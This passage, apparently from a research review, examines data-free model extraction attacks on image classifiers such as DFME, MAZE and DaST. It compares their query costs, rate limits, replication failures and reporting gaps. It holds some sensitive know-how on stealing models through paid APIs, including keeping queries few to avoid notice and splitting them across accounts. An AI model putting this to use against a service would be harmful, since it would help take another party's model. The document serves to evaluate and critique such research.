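DFME alters an image by a step of length 0.001 in a random direction. Spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-sized image, this typically changes each value by about 0.00002. An image file with 256 brightness levels has gaps of 0.0078 between levels on a scale from −1 to 1, over 400 times the typical change. Saving the altered image would therefore move at most about six values to the next level and leave the rest unchanged. The service would receive a different alteration from the one the attacker intended, so the estimated gradient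 would be much noisier.

Rounded answers cause a similar problem, because such a small step may leave the rounded probability unchanged. If the step changes a probability by 0.0003 and the service rounds to two decimals, the attacker would need a step about 33 times as long to change the probability by 0.01, and the slope may change over that distance. Attacks such as CaBaGE and DisGUIDE avoid this problem because they don't estimate the victim's gradient. Rounding does far less damage to the clone's training, since at two decimals no probability is off by more than 0.005.

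Some services return no probabilities. Zhang and colleagues say that commercial interfaces usually return only the most likely class, and cite Google BigQuery as an example. This rules out DFME in its original form, but all the label-only attacks remain possible.

Generators trained from scratch are harder to use against classifiers that take large images. A network that takes colour images 224 pixels square has 150,528 input values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 classifier, and estimating a gradient is correspondingly harder. The attacker could keep the search small by sending 32-pixel images and letting the service enlarge them. But the victim would then receive only blurred images, and the clone would learn nothing about how it responds to fine detail. An attacker with Stable Diffusion avoids both problems, because the generated images are already large and the attack needs no gradient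 from the victim.

### Money and time

The table shows what the query budgets of the Azure tests would cost at one to two dollars per thousand queries, the price Orekondy and colleagues quoted in 2018. It also shows how long the queries would take if a service accepted one or ten images a second from each customer. These two rates are illustrations, and actual limits vary by service and contract.

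| Queries | Cost | At 1 per second | At 10 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million (DaST, labels) | $20,000–40,000 | 231 days | 23 days |
| 9 million (DST) | $9,000–18,000 | 104 days | 10 days |
| 2 million (DaST, probabilities) | $2,000–4,000 | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 20,000 (QEDG) | $20–40 | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |

At these prices, a thief would pay at least $20,000 for DaST's label-only copy of a model that probably took two minutes to train on free data. The attack could still be worthwhile if the same method works on a model that is expensive to build, as it might. But a classifier worth stealing would almost certainly be harder to copy than the digit model, and DaST's label-only clone of a CIFAR-10 network reached only 20.35% accuracy.

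The cost of QEDG's 20,000 queries is negligible for any business, as is the $100 to $200 that DFTA's 100,000 queries would cost. Using a fifth as many queries therefore matters less for saving money than for avoiding notice. Model-Guardian's cut-off at 50,000 queries, for instance, would come after QEDG had finished but when DFTA was only halfway through.

Laboratory timings don't account for rate limits. Shi and colleagues report that their attack with 150,000 queries, including training, took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor. Under a limit of ten images a second, the queries alone would take more than four hours. Their attack would still suit a hosted service, because Stable Diffusion makes all the images before the first query, so the attacker can send them in any order and through several accounts at once. DaST's generator needs the answers to each batch before it can improve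 the next, so an attacker who split a batch across accounts would have to wait for all of them to finish before continuing.

### Whether anyone was watching

A company that sells predictions can see who is paying, how many queries they send and from where. Pei and colleagues and the DST paper both give the risk of detection as a reason to keep the number of queries low, but neither group tested that risk. Their papers report no alarms, blocked accounts or refused images, and describe no attempt to find out what would trigger them.

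Azure had little reason to flag the queries in these experiments, because the researchers who sent them had also deployed the model and appeared to be customers making heavy use of their own classifier. A company that sells access to its model has more reason to look for unusual queries. It can compare each client with the others, and would see a new customer sending millions of patterns that resemble no digit. Zhou and colleagues' 20 million queries show at most that the hosting platform could handle the traffic, not that a commercial seller would have let it continue.

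### Copying outside the laboratory

Model extraction happens in practice. In September 2026, US agencies issued an advisory describing large-scale copying of language models through their APIs. Those models take text queries and return long passages of text, so the advisory doesn't directly show whether synthetic images can be used to copy a classifier.

There appears to be no documented case of anyone stealing a commercial image classifier with synthetic queries. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a thief can run the clone privately and the owner may never learn that it exists. But without documented cases, estimates of the danger rest on experiments in which the researchers chose the victim model. In the cloud, that model has so far been a classifier of handwritten digits.

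## Replications and comparisons: why the reported figures disagree

Several groups have rerun DFME on CIFAR-10, and the resulting clones range from little better than guessing to good copies. Three figures are especially hard to reconcile. Truong and colleagues, who designed the attack, needed about 10 million queries with soft labels to reach 85% accuracy. Pei and colleagues gave the attack only hard labels and report 12.35% accuracy after 250,000 queries. The *DiMEx* paper reports 85.2% agreement after only 100,000 queries, also with hard labels.

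### Three measurements of DFME

The table adds Beetham and colleagues' hard-label results and the soft-label figure from *DiMEx*. The number of rounds assumes DFME's default settings.

| Reported by | Answers | Queries | Rounds | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | soft | 10.04 million | 5,600 | 85% accuracy |
| Beetham and colleagues | hard | 20 million | 11,000 | 56.35% or 68.40% accuracy, depending on the loss |
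| Pei and colleagues | hard | 250,000 | 140 | 12.35% accuracy |
| *DiMEx* | hard | 100,000 | 56 | 85.2% agreement |
| *DiMEx* | soft | 100,000 | 56 | 87.8% agreement |

Hard labels and a small query budget could explain why Pei and colleagues' figure is so far below the original figure. In Beetham and colleagues' tests, hiding the probabilities lowered DFME's accuracy by 20 to 32 points, even with 20 million queries. But the *DiMEx* clone also had only hard labels, and it had fewer queries than Pei and colleagues' clone, which makes its result surprising. Its soft-label result is just as surprising, because Truong and colleagues needed a hundred times as many rounds to reach similar accuracy.

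The choice between accuracy and agreement as the measure explains very little of the disagreement. When the victim classifies an image correctly, the clone is correct exactly when it agrees with the victim. The two measures can therefore differ only on images the victim gets wrong, and the gap between them is at most the victim's error rate. If the victim is 95% accurate, a clone with 85.2% agreement has an accuracy between 80.2% and 90.2%. Pei and colleagues also give a Cohen's kappa of 2.94% for their DFME clone. With ten equally common classes, chance agreement is 10%, so the raw agreement was about $0.0294\times0.9+0.1=12.6\%$.

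Tuning could matter more. Beetham and colleagues gained 12 points just by changing the clone's loss. Pei and colleagues' DFME results look low on SVHN, an easier task, where they report 20.16% with 250,000 hard labels and Beetham and colleagues reached 93.87% with 2 million. But on CIFAR-100, Pei and colleagues report 20.17% with 2 million hard labels, three times the accuracy that Beetham and colleagues got with 20 million, so Pei and colleagues' settings didn't always put DFME at a disadvantage.

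IDEAL's figures also vary widely. On CIFAR-10, IDEAL originally reported 68.82%, Rosenthal and colleagues corrected this to 20.40%, and Pei and colleagues report 33.88% with 50,000 queries. Their CIFAR-10 result may be higher than the corrected figure because they ran the published code with its uncounted copies, but that wouldn't explain their MNIST result of 58.82% with 20,000 queries, which is well below even the corrected 86.40%.

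*DiMEx* doesn't report how DFME was tuned for its experiments or adapted to hard labels, although DFME's original gradient estimate is almost always zero with hard labels. The victims started from weights trained on ImageNet, but the paper doesn't say whether the clones did too, which could make a large difference to the results.

### What pre-training changes

A network pre-trained on ImageNet can recognise edges, textures and many kinds of object before the attack starts. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, tested how this affects theft under common conditions. They trained three CIFAR-10 victims: a small network called SimpleNet (91.76% accuracy), a ResNet-34 trained from scratch (93.61%) and a ResNet-34 pre-trained on ImageNet (97.14%).

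The 180 attacks on each victim combined three clone architectures, three image sources, five query budgets and four ways of choosing queries. The SimpleNet clones started from scratch, and the ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 clones started from ImageNet weights. The images came from CIFAR-10 itself, from CINIC-10, which covers the same kinds of object, or from Stable Diffusion. Every victim returned only hard labels. The table shows agreement after 45,000 queries chosen at random.

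| Clone and source of the queries | SimpleNet victim | ResNet-34 victim from scratch | Pre-trained ResNet-34 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.61% | 91.41% | 90.33% |
| SimpleNet, Stable Diffusion | 68.35% | 68.34% | 51.01% |
| Pre-trained ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.71% | 93.40% | 95.44% |
| Pre-trained ResNet-18, CINIC-10 | 87.83% | 89.64% | 91.76% |
| Pre-trained ResNet-18, Stable Diffusion | 78.78% | 77.28% | 74.00% |

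With real photographs, pre-trained clones copied the pre-trained victim best, which Oliynyk and colleagues attribute to the victim's higher accuracy. In their tests with matching architectures, the clones reproduced at least 94% of the victims' correct predictions but only 21% to 51% of their mistakes, so a victim that makes fewer mistakes is easier to match.

With generated images the order reversed, and the pre-trained victim was the hardest to copy for both kinds of clone. The gap was 17 points for clones trained from scratch. They conclude that an attacker should train the clone the same way as the victim. That fits the SimpleNet results, but it doesn't explain why the pre-trained ResNet-18 clone also did worst against the pre-trained victim when trained on generated images.

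Earlier evidence on pre-trained victims mostly involved real images. *DiMEx* cites a 2025 finding by Raj, Varma and Arora that victims fine-tuned from vision transformers are easier to steal than convolutional networks, because models built on the same foundation share features. Atli and colleagues had found pre-trained victims easier to steal than victims trained from scratch, but Oliynyk and colleagues point out that all the clones in that study were pre-trained. Whether pre-training makes a victim easier to steal therefore seems to depend on the clone and the queries.

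Pre-training the clone matters most when there are few queries. The next table shows the agreement between clones trained with Stable Diffusion images as queries and the ResNet-34 victim that was trained from scratch.

| Queries | SimpleNet clone from scratch | Pre-trained ResNet-18 clone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.58% | 66.32% |
| 10,000 | 43.49% | 73.40% |
| 45,000 | 68.34% | 77.28% |

Some of the difference must come from the architecture, since SimpleNet is the weaker network. But a 42-point lead at 1,000 queries shows that comparisons of small-budget attacks aren't fair unless papers report how the clone was initialized.

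*DiMEx* reports 62.3% agreement for DFME after 10,000 hard labels, enough for only five full rounds of training. If the clones started from ImageNet weights, that could explain part of this high score, but probably not all of it, because DFME has no Stable Diffusion pictures to start from. Rerunning the same program with a clone trained from scratch, and again with noise as the queries, would show where the score comes from. The paper names random noise as a baseline but leaves it out of its main results table. For now, its DFME figures are a poor guide to how well the original attack works with few queries.

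Pre-training also complicates Oliynyk and colleagues' main claim. With active learning, their ResNet-18 clone reached 78.51% accuracy after 10,000 queries, which they describe as comparable to data-free attacks that use millions. But those attacks typically train both the generator and the clone from scratch, whereas this one starts with Stable Diffusion and a network pre-trained on ImageNet. Shi and colleagues reached 80.6% on CIFAR-10 with Stable Diffusion images and no queries, although they used 200,000 images. Without a clone trained on labels taken from the prompts, it is unclear how much of the 78.51% came from the victim.

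### The failed reproduction of MAZE

Kariyappa and colleagues reported 89.85% accuracy for MAZE on CIFAR-10, but when Truong and colleagues rebuilt the attack from the paper, their best clone reached 45.6%. Truong's group had asked for the code, but the MAZE group had declined to share it.

| | Published result | Truong and colleagues' rerun |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 clone | 89.85% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 victim | 92.26% | 95.5% |
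| CIFAR-10 queries | 30 million | 20 million |
| SVHN clone | 93.85% | 91.1% |
| SVHN victim | 95.25% | 96.2% |
| SVHN queries | 5 million | 2 million |

The SVHN results are close, so the rebuilt program evidently worked on an easy task. The smaller budget can hardly explain the 44-point gap on CIFAR-10, because DFME gained less than two points when its budget rose from 20 to 30 million queries.

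MAZE's known differences from DFME don't fully explain the failure either. MAZE uses KL divergence and estimates the gradient from ten random directions, but DFME still reached 76.7% when it used KL divergence and 85% when it used ten directions. Combining the two changes could be worse than making either alone, and the attacks also use different optimisers. Truong and colleagues note that MAZE reportedly failed to learn CIFAR-10 with a single direction, while DFME did well with one. Small changes in the set-up can apparently decide whether this kind of training works at all, so failing to reproduce a result from a written description is weak evidence that the result was wrong.

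The disagreement has carried over into later comparisons. In the DisGUIDE paper, Rosenthal and colleagues write that MAZE reports its CIFAR-10 accuracy after 20 million queries, but that was the rerun's budget, not the published experiment's. Sanyal and colleagues say their soft-label attack beats MAZE and DFME by about three points. That matches its lead over DFME's 88.1%, but it beats MAZE's published figure by only 1.4 points. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, by contrast, Oliynyk and colleagues list MAZE at 89.85% with 30 million queries. MAZE can therefore appear slightly ahead of DFME or far behind it, depending on which figure a paper uses.

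Kariyappa and colleagues' paper now links to public code, so anyone with a graphics processor can check the published figure. Kariyappa and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to the failed reproduction. The DST paper's rerun of MAZE on Azure doesn't settle whether the figure can be reproduced, because it used MNIST and measured only how well adversarial examples transferred.

### Tuning and stopping without real images

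A published query budget normally covers one successful run. An attacker who doesn't know the right settings also needs queries for the unsuccessful runs. For example, Truong and colleagues tried five different values for the number of random directions, and those runs took about 70 million queries in total just to reach 85% accuracy. Rosenthal and colleagues estimate that even a single 20-million-query run could cost up to $100,000, which is two and a half to five times what it would cost at the prices Orekondy and colleagues quote.

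An attacker could tune the attack on their own model instead of querying the victim, but the settings might not work on a very different victim, and CIFAR-10 results alone don't show whether they would.

Deciding when to stop training is also difficult, because a clone's accuracy can rise and fall. If it swings between 70% and 80%, a researcher who checks it on the real test set can report 80%, while an attacker who stops at an arbitrary point gets about 75% on average.

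The obvious substitute is to validate on held-out synthetic images. Oliynyk and colleagues tried this with 5,000 Stable Diffusion images, and the result was badly misleading. These are the accuracies of the ResNet-18 clones of the pre-trained victim.

| Queries | Accuracy on generated validation images | Accuracy on real test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.94% | 66.83% |
| 5,000 | 96.92% | 71.97% |
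| 10,000 | 97.38% | 70.46% |
| 20,000 | 97.58% | 69.01% |
| 45,000 | 97.74% | 73.81% |

The validation score overestimated real accuracy by 24 to 29 points. It also rose between 5,000 and 20,000 queries while real accuracy fell, so an attacker using it to choose a clone would have picked the worse one. With CINIC-10 photographs, the validation score underestimated real accuracy, at 77.50% against 91.44% after 45,000 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues infer that simple validation images lead attackers to overestimate their success, while difficult ones lead them to underestimate it.

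Validation can use queries too. Measuring agreement on 5,000 images requires querying the victim 5,000 times, which is five times the smallest budget in that study, and the stated budgets don't appear to include these queries. An attacker who generated the images from class names could use the prompts as labels without querying the victim, but that would measure how well the clone recognises Stable Diffusion's pictures rather than how well it copies the victim.

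### What the usual experiments have in common

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that few of the attacks are directly comparable. They sorted the attacks by the attacker's data, the kind of output the victim returns, and whether clone and victim share an architecture, which gives 24 possible combinations. No combination contains more than 11 papers, and a quarter contain none. Only a small fraction of the papers stated their threat model explicitly, and some of those didn't follow it.

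The attacks are hard to classify even by the data they use. In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues count an attack as data-free if the clone is trained without real images, regardless of the generator's training data. Black-Box Ripper would qualify under that rule because its clone trains only on the output of a GAN, but their table lists it among attacks that use unrelated real data.

The test problems are much less varied than the attacks. CIFAR-10 appears in 38 of the 47 papers and CIFAR-100 in only eight. All but two papers use CIFAR-10, MNIST or FashionMNIST. None attacks a vision transformer or any of the other more advanced architectures that perform best on CIFAR-10. Oliynyk and colleagues also calculate that data-free attacks typically send at least 100 queries per image in the victim's training set. DFME uses 20 million queries against CIFAR-10, or 400 per training image. At the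 same ratio, copying a classifier trained on a million photographs would take 400 million queries, though nobody knows whether the ratio holds for larger images and more classes.

Such budgets may also exceed what deployed services allow. A survey of practitioners that Oliynyk and colleagues cite found that outsiders can't query most deployed models at all, and that some allow fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries. But unlimited access was the second most common answer, so large budgets are possible for some services.

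The most common pairing is a ResNet-18 clone with a ResNet-34 victim. Using two networks from the same family may make the attacks look more effective than they are, as DaST's results suggest: its adversarial examples transferred better between two VGG networks. The evidence is less clear for agreement. Against the ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch, Oliynyk and colleagues' ResNet-18 clone reached 82.50% with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while a ResNet-34 clone reached 78.74%, so an exact match isn't always best. But both clones belong to the victim's family, and their only clone from another family also lacked pre-training, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the family.

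Papers often omit the information needed to separate these effects. Only seven of the 47 papers state whether the victim started from pre-trained weights, and 18 state this for the clone. Papers on synthetic queries also rarely report agreement between clone and victim. *Attackers Can Do Better* lists 14 earlier attacks that use artificial images, and agreement was reported for only one of them.

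Accuracy alone can give a false impression of how faithful a copy is. When Oliynyk and colleagues cloned the SimpleNet victim with a pre-trained ResNet-34 and 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, the clone reached 96.29% accuracy against the victim's 91.76%, a normalised accuracy of 1.05. But it agreed with the victim on only 91.95% of test images. A perfect classifier that had never queried the victim would have agreed on 91.76%, so the clone's agreement is hardly evidence that it copied the victim's particular behaviour.

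Transfer success rates are even harder to compare. In 12 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues examined, the largest permitted alteration ranged from 0.01 to 0.90, and larger alterations fool almost any classifier more easily. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, the same group measured transfer using a method that makes very small alterations and found rates between 0% and 16%. They suspect the alterations were too small to carry over to the victim, in which case the low rates are weak evidence about the clones.

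### What a comparable evaluation must state

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting most of the details below. The results above are also a reason to include repeated runs and a clone trained without queries.

- What the attacker has at the start, including class names, the number of classes, example images and any pre-trained generator.
- The architecture and starting weights of both victim and clone, and the victim's training data and accuracy.
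- Whether the victim returns soft or hard labels, and how the service rounds its answers and processes images.
- The total number of queries, counting altered copies, validation images and tuning runs.
- How the attacker chose the settings and the final clone without seeing the victim's test set.
- Accuracy and agreement on the complete test set at several budgets, with the spread over repeated runs.
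- The accuracy of the best clone that the same attacker could train without querying the victim.
- For adversarial examples, the method that produced them and the largest alteration it allowed.
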